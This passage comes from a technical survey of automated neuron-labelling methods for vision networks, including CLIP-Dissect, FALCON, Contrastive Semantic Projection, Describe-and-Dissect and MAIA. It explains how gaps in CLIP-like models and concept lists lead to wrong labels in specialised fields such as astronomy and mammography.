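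The next step fits weights $w_m$ so that $\sum_m w_m P_{i,m}$ is close to the unit's activation on image $i$. A penalty on the size of the weights pushes most of them to zero. The method then builds a short explanation one concept at a time. In each round it tries the ten highest-weighted concepts not yet chosen and adds the one that most improves the correlation with the unit's activations on separate validation images. It stops at ten concepts, or when the best addition raises the correlation by less than 0.02. Explanations contained an average of 4.7 concepts for units in the last block of ResNet-50 and 1.8 for units in the last block of ViT-B/16, a vision transformer.

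This removes the limit of one label per unit, but the weights can only combine concepts that SigLIP recognises. Oikarinen and Weng set $a$ and $b$ by comparing SigLIP's estimates with ImageNet's labels, including broader categories such as "animal". These two numbers scale and shift all the similarities in the same way, so they can't correct SigLIP's errors on one particular concept. The calibration also uses only ImageNet's images, so a score of 0.8 may not mean an 80% probability for an X-ray or a galaxy.

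The method also drops any concept whose five highest estimates average less than 0.5, to avoid concepts that are absent from the probe images. This also removes concepts that are present but that SigLIP fails to recognise. If a unit responds to one of these, its explanation uses other words, and the user has no sign that the right one was a candidate.

Oikarinen and Weng also tested how the choice of labelling model and concept list affects the explanations. They used a simulation score, which is the correlation between a unit's real activations and those that a second model predicts from the explanation. Replacing SigLIP with an older CLIP model as the labelling model lowered the average score from 0.38 to 0.32. Replacing their list of 8,438 concepts with the 20,000 common English words lowered it to 0.36, even though the new list was more than twice as long.

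Part of the gap between SigLIP and CLIP may come from the judge, which was itself a larger SigLIP model. When Oikarinen and Weng used a CLIP model as the judge instead, the SigLIP explanations' score fell from 0.38 to 0.30, the largest drop of any method, but it was still the highest score. A version of Linear Explanations that takes $P$ from human labels doesn't need a pretrained labelling model, but it again requires annotated images. It scored 0.29 with the original judge and 0.25 with the CLIP judge.

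### Contrastive images and FALCON

Most pictures of a spider's web also contain a spider, so a web detector can easily get the label "spider", just as a stripe detector can get "zebra". Contrastive images, which resemble the images that activate a unit most but hardly activate it themselves, can show whether the label is right. If pictures of spiders without webs hardly activate the unit, "spider" is probably wrong.

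FALCON introduced this idea to neuron labelling. Kalibhat, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Subspaces in Image Representations*, crop a unit's top images to the active regions and use CLIP to find the five best-matching captions for each crop. The captions come from LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million images and captions from the web. FALCON splits them into nouns, verbs, adjectives and noun phrases, then scores each word $w$ by

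$$\mathrm{score}(w)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{p}\,C^{w}_{i,p},$$

where $n$ is the number of crops. $C^{w}_{i,p}$ is CLIP's similarity between crop $i$ and its $p$-th caption if the caption contains the word, and 0 otherwise. A word needs a score of about 0.08 to count. If a matching caption typically has a similarity of 0.3, the word must appear in captions for a little over a quarter of the crops.

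FALCON then runs the same procedure on contrastive images and deletes every word that both sets of images produce. In one example, the top images show komondors, large white dogs with corded coats. The contrastive images also produce "dog" and "white", so FALCON removes those words and keeps "shaggy", "coat", "komondor" and "corded".

Kalibhat and colleagues choose the contrastive images using the target model's features. Each image must activate the unit less than average but closely match the top images in its other features. Because this choice doesn't involve CLIP, FALCON can find an informative pair of images even if CLIP cannot distinguish them. However, CLIP must still produce different captions for the two sets, or the deletion step will remove the right word along with the wrong ones.

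Deleting a word can also make a description less accurate, because the word may be partly relevant, as Bouanani, Berend and colleagues (2026) point out in *Contrastive Semantic Projection*.

FALCON labels a single feature only if more than ten images strongly activate it, which was true of only about 20% of the final-layer features Kalibhat and colleagues studied. To cover more of the network, they also label groups of features. In one network, one feature responded to both rockets and morel mushrooms, and another to both fly agaric mushrooms and coral, but the images that strongly activated both features showed only morel textures. FALCON keeps a group only if its images are similar to one another in CLIP's embedding. *CoSy* gives the similarity threshold as 0.8. A group can therefore be rejected because CLIP's embedding doesn't capture what its images have in common.

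With web captions, the user doesn't have to write a concept list, but the captions must contain the right word and CLIP must match it to the right images. Kalibhat and colleagues acknowledge that some target models may work with data "unknown to CLIP". For chest X-rays, they suggest a medical vision-language model and words from radiology reports.

### Contrastive Semantic Projection

Contrastive Semantic Projection, or CSP, subtracts embeddings instead of deleting words. For each top image, Bouanani and colleagues look for the most similar probe image, measured by CLIP, that activates the unit less than average. Write $I_i^+$ for the embedding of the top image and $I_i^-$ for that of its contrastive partner, both of length 1. CSP calculates

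$$v_i(\gamma)=I_i^+-\gamma\,(I_i^+\cdot I_i^-)\,I_i^-,\qquad 0\le\gamma\le1.$$

The inner product measures how much of the first embedding points in the direction of the second. CSP removes all of this shared part at $\gamma=1$ and none of it at $\gamma=0$. It then adds up the results for all the top images, giving more weight to those that activate the unit more strongly. As in SemanticLens, the label is the text that best matches the resulting vector.

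Bouanani and colleagues illustrate the method with a unit that responds to cartons but whose top images often contain cats. The contrastive images show cats without cartons. Suppose, with invented numbers, that embeddings have just two coordinates, one for "cat" and one for "carton". A top image has the embedding (0.8, 0.6), and its partner has (1, 0). Their inner product is 0.8, so full subtraction leaves (0, 0.6). The candidate texts are "cat" at (1, 0), "carton" at (0, 1) and "cat in carton" at (0.71, 0.71), which gives these scores:

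| $\gamma$ | Remaining vector | "cat" | "carton" | "cat in carton" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | (0.4, 0.6) | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| 1 | (0, 0.6) | 0 | 0.60 | 0.42 |

If the list contains only the single words, the label changes from "cat" to "carton" as soon as $\gamma$ passes 0.25. If the list also contains the phrase "cat in carton", a moderate $\gamma$ produces that phrase and full subtraction produces "carton". Full subtraction gives the right label for a unit that responds to any carton. But if the unit responds only when both the cat and the carton are present, full subtraction removes half of the concept, a risk that Bouanani and colleagues acknowledge.

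Subtracting contrastive images can remove too much, a problem called over-projection. One feature of a sparse autoencoder responded to elephants, and methods without contrastive images labelled it "elephant". Its contrastive images showed other animals from the same habitat. Subtracting these images removed much of what elephants share with other animals, and CSP chose "elephant tree", a plant. The name probably scored well because its text embedding still reflects the word "elephant". With $\gamma=0.5$, the label became "African elephant".

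The risk grows as the two sets of images become more alike. If a top image and its partner have a similarity of $s$, full subtraction leaves a vector of length $\sqrt{1-s^2}$. At $s=0.6$ this is 0.8, but at $s=0.96$ it is only 0.28. When the remainder is that short, small quirks of the two photographs can decide the label. In a test on skin images, the average similarity between the two sets was 0.96, and $\gamma=0.5$ worked better than $\gamma=1$. This problem is likely to be common in specialised collections, because CLIP-like models may embed all the images in such a collection close together.

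CSP improved on CLIP-Dissect and SemanticLens for everyday images, as judged by how strongly units responded to pictures generated from their labels. Bouanani and colleagues have no rule for choosing $\gamma$ in advance. On ResNet-50, stronger subtraction kept improving the labels up to $\gamma=1$, but for one set of sparse autoencoder features the best value was 0.9. The best value for photographs may be too high for other kinds of images.

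CSP relies on the labelling model more than FALCON does, because that model also chooses the contrastive images. Suppose a unit distinguishes two textures that CLIP embeds almost identically. CLIP is likely to pair an image of one with an image of the other, and the subtraction will then remove nearly everything they contain, including any small difference CLIP had captured. Bouanani and colleagues say that CLIP's blind spots affect both steps.

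### Writing descriptions instead of choosing from a list

Describe-and-Dissect uses models that generate text, so the user doesn't need a concept list. In *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*, Bai, Iyer and colleagues (2025) add crops of the active regions to the probe images and collect the images that activate a unit most. BLIP, an image-captioning model, describes each image separately. OpenAI's language model GPT-3.5 Turbo then uses the captions to generate five candidate descriptions of what most of them have in common. GPT-3.5 never receives the images, so it can't recover a detail that BLIP left out.

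The last step tests the five candidates on the target model. Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text, makes ten pictures for each description. Bai and colleagues run all 50 through the target model and rank them by the unit's activation. A candidate does well if its best five pictures rank near the top. Its final score is

$$(N-r_j)\,E_j,$$

where $N=5$ is the number of candidates and $r_j$ is candidate $j$'s place in the ranking. $E_j$ is the average CLIP similarity between its generated pictures and the unit's real top images. Counting places from 1, the best candidate gets a factor of 4 and the next a factor of 3. The runner-up can win only if its CLIP similarity is more than a third higher, so the unit's own response usually decides.

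Testing candidate descriptions with generated images can expose a wrong one, which CLIP-Dissect cannot do. If BLIP labels the images that activate a spiderweb detector "spiders", generated pictures of spiders without webs should activate the unit only weakly. But the test is limited to the five candidates, and Stable Diffusion must be able to draw each one. Human raters preferred these descriptions to those of CLIP-Dissect and MILAN.

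Bai and colleagues also replaced BLIP with CLIP and a list of 20,000 words. For the final layer of ResNet-50, whose units correspond to ImageNet classes, the results were almost as good as with BLIP. In hidden layers, the single-word descriptions were noticeably less expressive. Free text therefore seems to help most where a unit's role has no common name.

The method's results need careful interpretation outside everyday photographs. In a network that classifies satellite images by land cover, Describe-and-Dissect labelled 41.65% of the units in the last block "fishing". Deleting all of them left the accuracy for every class unchanged to two decimal places, and Bai and colleagues concluded that the units were irrelevant to the task. The units may never activate, in which case all probe images tie for first place and the "top" images could be whichever come first in the files. The probe set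 included ImageNet, whose first class is the tench, a fish often photographed in an angler's hands, so the label would then reflect the order of the files rather than the network.

Another approach uses a vision-language model, which can answer questions about images, to propose candidate labels and a CLIP-like model to choose among them. Bouanani and colleagues show InternVL3 two grids of nine images, one with a unit's top images and the other with their contrastive partners. They ask it for three concepts of up to four words each that appear in every image of the first grid and none of the second. For 200 sparse autoencoder features, models in the InternVL family produced an average of 529 different labels out of 600, compared with 390 when they saw only the top images.

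CSP then scores the proposals together with the class names of ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet. For one unit, CSP chose "miniature golf" when the proposals were based only on top images. With contrastive images added, InternVL3 suggested "green court", and CSP chose that instead. The choice still depends on CLIP, which may rank a correct proposal below a familiar wrong one. On skin images, the InternVL models mostly suggested generic, non-medical labels, so Bouanani and colleagues switched to GPT-5.2.

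### Agents that run experiments

MAIA goes further by letting a model design its own tests. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) gave GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts text and images, tools that it could call by writing Python programs. GPT-4V could retrieve the 15 ImageNet validation images that most activated a unit, generate new images, edit existing ones and measure the unit's activation on any of them.

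If the top images show pets wearing bow ties, MAIA can generate images of a child in a bow tie and a pet without one, then compare the activations. It can also create combinations that are rare in photo collections, such as a horse with antelope horns. After each experiment it revises its hypothesis, and at the end it writes a longer description and a short label. MAIA isn't limited to a list of concepts, and it doesn't use a CLIP-like model to choose the label.

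The measurements come from the target model, so they can refute GPT-4V's hypotheses. But the method still depends on GPT-4V proposing the right hypothesis and recognising what the images show, and on the image generator drawing what the prompt describes. MAIA used Stable Diffusion v1.5, which encodes prompts with CLIP's text encoder. If CLIP represents a technical term poorly, the generator may produce the wrong picture, and a low activation would then count against a correct label.

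Rott Shaham and colleagues found that MAIA still needed human guidance to avoid confirmation bias and drawing conclusions from too few images. To reduce the bias, they let MAIA send images to a new copy of GPT-4V that had no access to the earlier experiments. This can correct a biased reading, but it can't supply a concept that GPT-4V lacks, because both copies have the same gaps in their knowledge.

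Later versions of MAIA use newer models. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) replaced GPT-4V with GPT-4o and found the open models available then inadequate, because they wrote code that didn't run, lost track of the images in long prompts and accepted only one image at a time. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and let the agent reuse results from earlier programs. By October 2026, *AnyBottle* (2026) had adapted MAIA's instructions for vision-language models that run on a user's own computers, with up to 25 rounds of experiments per unit. Better models should make fewer coding and reasoning mistakes, but whether they know more about a specialised field depends on their training data.

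### Outlines from a segmentation model

In open-vocabulary compositional explanations, La Rosa and Gilpin compare regions as Network Dissection does, but they replace the human outlines with ones from CAT-Seg, a segmentation model that builds on CLIP and accepts any list of words. CAT-Seg assigns every pixel to the most likely word on the list. The user can supply separate lists for objects, parts and colours, and CAT-Seg makes a set of outlines for each.

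The method divides a unit's activations into five ranges, from weak to strong. For each range, it searches for a combination of up to three concepts whose outlines best overlap the places where the activation falls in that range. The combinations use "and", "or" and "and not", as in "(cat and white) or dog". The method therefore takes positions in the image into account again and allows a unit to have several meanings.

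La Rosa and Gilpin compared CAT-Seg's outlines with human ones for 512 units of a ResNet-18 trained on scenes. For the strongest activations, the average overlap was 0.079 with CAT-Seg's outlines and 0.070 with human ones. For the weakest, it was 0.212 with CAT-Seg's and 0.219 with human ones. These similar scores suggest that, for ordinary scenes, automatic outlines can replace human ones without making the explanations fit worse. They don't prove that CAT-Seg's outlines are correct, because each score measures overlap with whichever outlines the method used.

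CAT-Seg must label each pixel with a word from the list. If the right word is missing, or CAT-Seg doesn't recognise what that word refers to, it gives the pixels another label, so it can outline a region precisely but name it wrongly.

### Concept bottleneck models

The same dependence affects networks designed to be interpretable. A concept bottleneck model first scores an image for a set of named concepts, such as "red beak" or "long legs", and then predicts the class from those scores alone. Early versions needed people to annotate the training images for every concept. Label-free versions replace these annotations with scores from a CLIP-like model.

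In many label-free versions, the name is chosen first, and a unit is then trained to match CLIP's similarity scores for that name. If CLIP confuses long legs with shallow water, the unit called "long legs" learns to detect water. Checking the unit against CLIP will confirm the name, because both make the same mistake. The model may still classify herons accurately, since most herons in photographs stand in water. A user who corrects the "long legs" score by hand, intending to change the model's information about the bird, would instead change its information about the background.

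Other bottleneck models train a sparse autoencoder and then name its features. *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* names them with CLIP-Dissect, and *AnyBottle* includes MAIA as a labelling agent. In these models, a wrong name does not change the feature, so a user can relabel it with a better model without retraining the classifier.

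## How a gap in the pretrained model becomes a wrong label

Oikarinen and Weng warn that CLIP-Dissect works well only on images and concepts that CLIP handles well. They write that it may fail for networks whose tasks require highly specific knowledge, such as classifying astronomical images, and they propose using a CLIP-like model trained for the relevant field. Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2024), in *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods*, object that CLIP-Dissect is hard to transfer to specialised fields because those fields lack both a ready-made concept list and a suitable pretrained model. They also doubt that a list of common English words is fine-grained enough for gene studies or medical diagnosis.

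Mammography now has a specialised model and a concept list, but someone had to build them. *Mammo-CLIP Dissect* uses Mammo-CLIP, a CLIP-like model trained on mammograms and radiology reports, and adds a concept list written with two radiologists. The alternative that Dalal and colleagues propose needs no pretrained labelling model, but it needs images in which people have listed the objects, and these are also scarce in specialised fields.

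### Four gaps behind similar labels

In a network that sorts galaxies by shape, CLIP-Dissect might label a unit "snail" when the unit responds to spiral arms. At least four faults could produce this label, and each needs a different repair.

CLIP's image encoder may give spiral galaxies nearly the same embedding as other galaxies, in which case changing the concept list won't help. Typically, units with visibly different top images then get the same label, or their labels change whenever the probe images do. To check for this without using any words, one can sort a few hundred images by hand and train a simple classifier on their embeddings. If the classifier can't separate the groups, the field needs a labelling model trained on its own images.

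The cause may sometimes be image resolution. The mammograms in *Mammo-CLIP Dissect* measure 1,520 by 912 pixels, while the version of CLIP examined in *From Colors to Classes* takes images of 224 by 224 pixels. Shrinking a mammogram to that size would reduce a calcium deposit five pixels tall to less than one pixel.

If the classifier does separate the groups, the problem may be that the text encoder doesn't place "spiral arm" near the right images. Parashar, Lin and colleagues (2023) isolated this problem in *Prompting Scientific Names for Zero-Shot Species Recognition*, using photographs of 200 bird species. On the same images, the same open-source version of CLIP was 76.27% accurate with common English names as candidate labels, but only 6.92% accurate with scientific names. When this is the problem, replacing a term with a synonym changes the label, and the fix is to use the synonym.

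A term can fail even if it occurs in the training captions. Parashar and colleagues found 190 of the 200 scientific names in the captions, so success seems to depend on how often a name appears and with which pictures. Translating scientific names into common ones raised accuracy only from 9.21% to 20.17% across 810 species of animals, plants and fungi, so most of the errors there had some other cause.

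The concept list may also lack the term. "Spiral arm" could not be chosen as a label in the main CLIP-Dissect experiments, because that list contains only single words. The unit then gets the nearest word available, which may be too broad ("galaxy") or a visual analogy ("snail"). Adding the term fixes the label if CLIP connects it to the images. Oikarinen and Weng measured the effect on the final layer of ResNet-50, where the correct names are known. They used a separate language model to score how closely each label matched the correct name, with 1 as a perfect match. The average score was 0.53 with 20,000 common words and 0.97 with a list of the class names themselves. CLIP could evidently connect those names to the images, so the lower score was mostly due to the word list.

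Finally, the probe images may not show the pattern the unit detects. The unit's top images then activate it only weakly, and the label describes something they happen to share. One sign of this is that the unit activates far more strongly on some images from the field than on any probe image. Adding images from the field to the probe set fixes the problem. With the class names as the concept list, CLIP-Dissect correctly named 95.0% of ResNet-50's final-layer units using ImageNet's validation images, but only 46.2% using the small pictures of CIFAR-100, which lack many of the classes.

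*From Colors to Classes* may have run into this problem. It examined vision transformers retrained to classify blood cells under the microscope, but used probe images from ImageNet and Broden. After retraining, more units got labels for colours and textures. The paper interprets this as a shift towards features that matter for blood cells, which may be right. But a unit that responds to a cell's stained nucleus might get the label "purple" only because colour is all the nucleus shares with an everyday photograph.

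The labels alone rarely show which fault is present. In a network that Dalal and colleagues trained on ten kinds of scene, CLIP-Dissect labelled seven units "restaurants" and another "mississauga", the name of a Canadian city. The list may have lacked a better word, CLIP may have matched the images badly, or several of the units may do much the same thing. It makes sense to start with the easiest checks, adding new terms and synonyms, then to add probe images, and to replace the labelling model only if those fail.

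### Why an unknown concept scores zero

SoftWPMI compares how well a concept fits a unit's top images with how well it fits the top images of the layer's units on average. Suppose that CLIP gives "spiral arm" the same probability $p$ on every probe image, because nothing in its embeddings connects the phrase to some galaxies more than others. Write $m_r$ for the membership of the image that ranks $r$-th for a unit. The expected probability for that unit is then

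$$R=\prod_{r=1}^{100}\bigl[1+m_r(p-1)\bigr].$$

Membership depends only on rank, so the same hundred numbers go into this product for every unit. $R$ is therefore the same for every unit, and so is the average over the layer. With $\lambda=1$, the score is

$$\log R-\log R=0.$$

The score doesn't depend on the value of $p$, so it can't distinguish a word that is true of every image, such as "galaxy", from a word that CLIP doesn't connect to anything in particular.

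A word that scores 0 is almost never chosen as a unit's label. CLIP's probabilities for each image add up to 1 over the concept list, so if some words are less probable on the unit's top images than on those of other units, other words must be more probable. Some word will therefore almost certainly score above 0, unless CLIP's probabilities for the unit's top images match those for the rest of the layer.

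In the following example, with invented numbers, two images have nonzero membership in the top set.

| | "spiral arm" | "snail" |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP's probability for image 1 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| CLIP's probability for image 2 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| Factor from image 1 (membership 0.9) | 0.145 | 0.415 |
| Factor from image 2 (membership 0.8) | 0.240 | 0.480 |
| Product of the factors | 0.035 | 0.199 |
| Average product over the layer | 0.035 | 0.150 |
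| Score | 0 | 0.28 |

"Snail" has the highest score, $\ln(0.199/0.150)\approx0.28$. The word makes some sense because a snail's shell is also a spiral, and captions on the internet presumably mention snails more often than spiral arms. Somebody who looks at the top images could use the label as a clue, but a search through thousands of labels for astronomical terms would miss the unit.

### Why there is no warning

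The highest-scoring concept always becomes the label, so even a unit with no clear meaning gets one. CLIP-Dissect labelled one unit in an early layer of ResNet-152 "music", although neither MILAN nor the human annotators found a clear concept for it.

*Mammo-CLIP Dissect* contains a more extreme case. Its baseline labelling model combined an image encoder pretrained on ImageNet with a text encoder pretrained on biomedical text, and the paper describes no training to make the two match images with words. The procedure still produced labels, and in the middle layers they came mainly from mammography categories. This is weak evidence that the labels were right, because 369 of the 763 entries in the concept list are mammography terms, and picking entries at random would produce one almost half the time.

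Repeating the procedure on resampled probe images doesn't expose this kind of error either. Yan and colleagues can guarantee that their set of candidate labels probably contains the right one, but only under two assumptions. The right concept must be on the list, and its similarity to the unit must exceed that of every other concept by some margin $\Delta>0$. For several simpler scores, they show that the chance of choosing a wrong concept in a single run is at most

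$$|C|\,e^{-\Delta^2N/(4c^2)},$$

where $|C|$ is the length of the concept list, $N$ is the number of probe images and $c$ is a constant that depends on the score. Halving the margin therefore means that one needs four times as many images for the same bound. If CLIP's embeddings make "snail" a better match than "spiral arm", there is no positive margin and the guarantee doesn't apply, however many images one adds.

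### Cut-offs and unlabelled units

One safeguard is to leave a unit unlabelled if its winning score is low. Oikarinen and Weng set their cut-off at 0.16 using somewhat subjective ratings from two evaluators, who agreed on 68.4% of units and gave opposite answers (yes and no) for only 2.4%. A bigger problem for specialised fields is that all the rated units came from networks trained on everyday objects and scenes, which CLIP covers well. A high score for those units usually means that the word is right, but in a field that CLIP covers poorly, it means only that some word fits the unit's images better than it fits other units' images.

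With 20,000 words and the standard settings, a word of average probability reaches 0.16 when its cosine similarity to a unit's top images is only about 0.03 higher than its similarity to other units' top images. "Snail" would pass if it were that much more similar to pictures of spiral galaxies than to pictures of other galaxies.

The same cut-off is easier to pass when the concept list is shorter, because the softmax gives each concept a higher probability. With the 763 concepts in the mammography list and otherwise the same settings, an advantage of about 0.0015 would be enough to pass. Keeping the cut-off at 0.16 with a short specialist list is therefore almost the same as having no cut-off.

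*From Colors to Classes* uses each layer's mean score as the threshold instead of a fixed number. For its vision transformers, these thresholds averaged between 0.17 and 0.21, and roughly 310 to 330 of the 768 units in a layer passed. The mean adjusts to the scale of the scores, but some units will always be above it, so even if every label in a layer were wrong, those with the highest scores would still pass. The paper acknowledges that a mean cut-off also hides real differences in how interpretable layers and models are.

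*Mammo-CLIP Dissect* also uses layer means, which were higher with the mammography-trained labelling model than with the baseline. The network under study changed too, and either change could have raised the means, so the result doesn't establish that the mean score can reveal a poor labelling model. The threshold that Dreyer and colleagues use in SemanticLens should catch units that no text fits, but not units that a wrong text fits well.

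*Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models* (Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues, 2024) tested how well a cut-off on CLIP's probability detects a missing answer in image classification. ImageNet's 50,000 validation images were run through CLIP twice, first with all 1,000 class names, when CLIP got 31,023 images right, and then with each image's correct name removed, so that every answer was wrong. A cut-off that keeps 95% of the right answers also lets through about 34,000 of the 50,000 wrong ones. A cut-off strict enough to make 95% of the accepted answers correct keeps only 3.4% of the right ones. The best of the five other models tested kept 11.1%.

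CLIP-Dissect should do better than this when mistakes differ from image to image, because it pools a hundred images and the mistakes partly cancel out. Pooling doesn't help when all the images point to the same wrong word, as in the snail example.

Lengthening the list to avoid missing names can improve or worsen the results. When Miller and colleagues added further class names, the models became less accurate and worse at detecting missing answers. Oikarinen and Weng found the opposite for neuron labels, whose average match with the correct name rose from 0.42 to 0.53 as the list grew from 3,000 to 20,000 common words. These results are compatible because Miller and colleagues added wrong names to a list that already contained the right ones, whereas a longer list of English words also includes more of the right words. For a specialised field, this favours a list that covers the field's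 own terms thoroughly and adds a limited number of everyday words. The everyday words help reveal when a labelling model is unsuitable, for example if it often chooses "violin" for mammograms.

Nonsense words can serve a similar purpose. Miller and colleagues added 2,500 random strings of letters to the class names and treated an image as unknown if one of the strings scored highest. This reduced CLIP's wrong answers in the second run from 50,000 to 35,092, but also lowered its accuracy in the first run from 62.1% to 57.3%. A user of CLIP-Dissect could add such strings to the concept list and distrust any label that scores no higher than the best of them. This would catch words that fit by chance, but probably not "snail", which fits spiral galaxies because the two look alike.

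## Measurements of which concepts CLIP-like models know

Most evidence about what CLIP-like models know comes from how accurately they classify images. When OpenAI introduced CLIP in 2021, it compared zero-shot CLIP with classifiers trained on ResNet-50 features of labelled images. CLIP did better on many sets of everyday photographs but did poorly on several specialised tasks, including detecting tumours in lymph node tissue. Its largest deficit, 37.1 percentage points, was on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images sorted by land use.

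CLIP does much better in a specialised field after further training on images from that field. *S-CLIP* (2023), which presents a training method for fields with few captions, includes zero-shot tests on five sets of aerial and satellite images. The original CLIP with a ViT-B/32 image encoder averaged 61.7% across them. Further training on captioned images from the field raised the average to 77.5%, and adding images without captions raised it to 80.5%. Without further training, switching to ViT-B/16, which divides images into smaller patches, raised the average only to 65.8%.

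### Counting concepts in the training data

CLIP may have these weaknesses because it saw few satellite images or tumours in training. OpenAI's training data are private, but other groups have trained CLIP models on public collections. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, searched four of these collections, ranging from 3 million to 400 million image-caption pairs, and tested ten CLIP models trained on them.

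The concepts came from the test sets. For classification, they were the class names, such as "tench". For retrieval, which means finding the image for a caption or the caption for an image, they were the nouns in the captions. Including the prompts for image generators, the 27 test sets produced 4,029 concepts. The 17 classification sets cover birds, flowers, food, cars, aircraft, textures, satellite images and other subjects, but they include no medical or astronomical images.

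Udandarao and colleagues searched the captions with an index that links each word to every caption containing it. A concept of several words counts as present if all its words occur somewhere in the caption, so a caption about a spiral staircase and a broken arm would count towards "spiral arm". They searched the images with RAM++, a model that tags pictures with concepts from a list, and gave it a description of each concept written by GPT-4. They accepted a tag only if RAM++ gave it a probability of at least 0.7, a strict threshold that misses some real examples but lets in few false ones.

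The frequency of a concept $c$ in a collection $D$ is the number of pairs in which both searches find it:

$$f(c)=\bigl|\{(x,t)\in D:\ c\text{ appears in image }x\text{ and in caption }t\}\bigr|.$$

Both searches are necessary because many captions do not describe their pictures. Image and caption had no concept in common in 5% of pairs in LAION-400M, the largest collection, and in 36% of pairs in YFCC-15M, whose captions Flickr users wrote. Udandarao and colleagues checked 200 pairs from each collection by hand and got similar figures, 7% and 40.5%.

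### Accuracy and the logarithm of frequency

Zero-shot accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of frequency:

$$\text{accuracy}(c)\approx\alpha+\beta\log_{10}f(c).$$

Each tenfold increase in a concept's frequency therefore adds about $\beta$ percentage points to classification accuracy. Retrieval followed the same pattern. The table gives average classification accuracy, in per cent, for four models that use ViT-B/16 as their image encoder.

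| Training data | Frequency 0 | 1–10 | 10–100 | 100–1,000 | 1,000–10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-3M | 4.3 | 12.0 | 17.2 | 27.5 | 39.2 |
| CC-12M | 16.5 | 25.6 | 32.1 | 45.7 | 57.1 |
| YFCC-15M | 20.8 | 25.1 | 29.7 | 38.7 | 46.0 |
| LAION-400M | 51.8 | 52.1 | 57.1 | 61.3 | 70.7 |

From the 1–10 column to the last column, frequency rises about a thousandfold, and accuracy rises by 27 points for the CC-3M model and 19 points for the LAION-400M model. That is about 9 and 6 points, respectively, for each tenfold increase in frequency. If the trend holds for a single concept, raising the LAION-400M model's accuracy on it from 57% to 71% would take about a hundred times as many captioned images.

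More than two thirds of the concepts were very rare relative to the size of the collections. The same concepts also tended to be common or rare in each collection, with correlations between 0.63 and 0.97, although the collections' makers had gathered and filtered them differently. If someone checks a unit's label by repeating the procedure with another web-trained model, that model may therefore know the same concepts poorly, so agreement between the two models is weaker evidence for the label than it seems.

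In CC-3M and CC-12M, accuracy also dipped for very common concepts, those with more than about 10,000 images. Udandarao and colleagues suggest that many of the words for these concepts are ambiguous ("watch", "bear", "bridge") or cover very varied things ("dog"). Both kinds of words are also frequent in lists of common English words, such as the 20,000-word list Oikarinen and Weng used for CLIP-Dissect.

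### Concepts with a count of zero

The main analysis leaves out concepts with a frequency of zero, because the search may have missed them. Udandarao and colleagues report these concepts separately and conclude that models do significantly worse on them. This is true for the smaller collections, but the three models trained on LAION-400M scored about the same on zero-frequency concepts as on those with 1 to 10 images: 51.8% against 52.1% for the ViT-B/16 model, and 47.4% against 46.4% and 60.4% against 58.9% for the other two.

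Many of the concepts with a count of zero were probably in LAION-400M. The image search was strict, and the caption search needed the exact word, so a picture captioned with a synonym would not count. The models may also have recognised some concepts from similar ones, or picked the right name because the other names on the list fitted worse. The accuracy figures can't separate these explanations. A count of zero is therefore a poor reason to leave a term off a concept list.

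### Does frequency cause the difference?

A collection with many pictures of a concept is more likely to contain near-copies of the test images, which could produce the trend by itself. To check this, Udandarao and colleagues took a version of LAION with 200 million pairs and removed the 50 million images most similar to test images. A CLIP model trained on the remaining 150 million was much less accurate overall, but its accuracy still rose with the logarithm of a concept's frequency. The trend also appeared in a model trained on 30 million artificial images and captions with a different mix of concepts, and in models with modified training objectives.

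These controls don't rule out that rare concepts are inherently harder to recognise. The rarest ones include aircraft such as the A310 and small birds such as the veery, which look much like related aircraft and birds. CLIP might confuse them with these lookalikes even after training on a million captioned examples of each. A more decisive experiment would be to train several models on different numbers of pictures of the same concept and compare their accuracy on it.

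The link between how often a concept appears in the training data and how accurately CLIP recognises it is weaker for individual classes. *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?* (Wen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) compared the two for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. CLIP's accuracy depended less on frequency than did the accuracy of classifiers trained on ordinary class labels, and the dependence weakened as the training data grew.

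Wen and colleagues attribute part of this to contrastive training. In their data, a batch of 1,024 pairs contained about 600 of the 1,000 classes, so each rare class was contrasted with only some of the common ones at a time. When they trained an ordinary classifier on a random subset of classes at each step, its bias towards common classes also fell. More descriptive captions made CLIP more accurate and less dependent on how often a class appeared.

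The two studies are compatible. Udandarao and colleagues average over all concepts in a frequency range, and that average can rise steadily even if models do well on many rare concepts. The smaller rise for LAION-400M also fits the finding that frequency matters less as datasets grow, although its rare concepts differ from those in CC-3M. Frequency is therefore a reasonable way to estimate how well a model covers a whole field, but it does not reliably show whether the model knows a particular term.

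### Familiar things in unfamiliar combinations

A model may recognise two objects separately and still do badly when they appear together. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025) applies the same counting method to photographs whose combinations of objects never occur in the training data. The training frequency of the individual objects again predicted performance, consistently across CLIP models of different designs and sizes.

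*Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) measures how much more often two concepts occur together than chance would produce:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(a,b)=\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}.$$

This is pointwise mutual information (PMI), which gives WPMI its name. CLIP's accuracy on artificial images of many concept pairs had a correlation of 0.99 with the PMI of the concepts shown, with an accuracy gap of 18%. Making the model larger helped only a little.

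This could affect the search for shortcuts in specialised networks. Suppose a unit in a skin-cancer classifier responds to the rulers that doctors sometimes place beside a mole. CLIP has probably learned to recognise rulers on desks and in toolboxes, but it may be worse at recognising them on skin. The unit could then get a label that describes the skin instead of "ruler", even though "ruler" is an everyday word and is on the list.

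### Rare concepts and better training data

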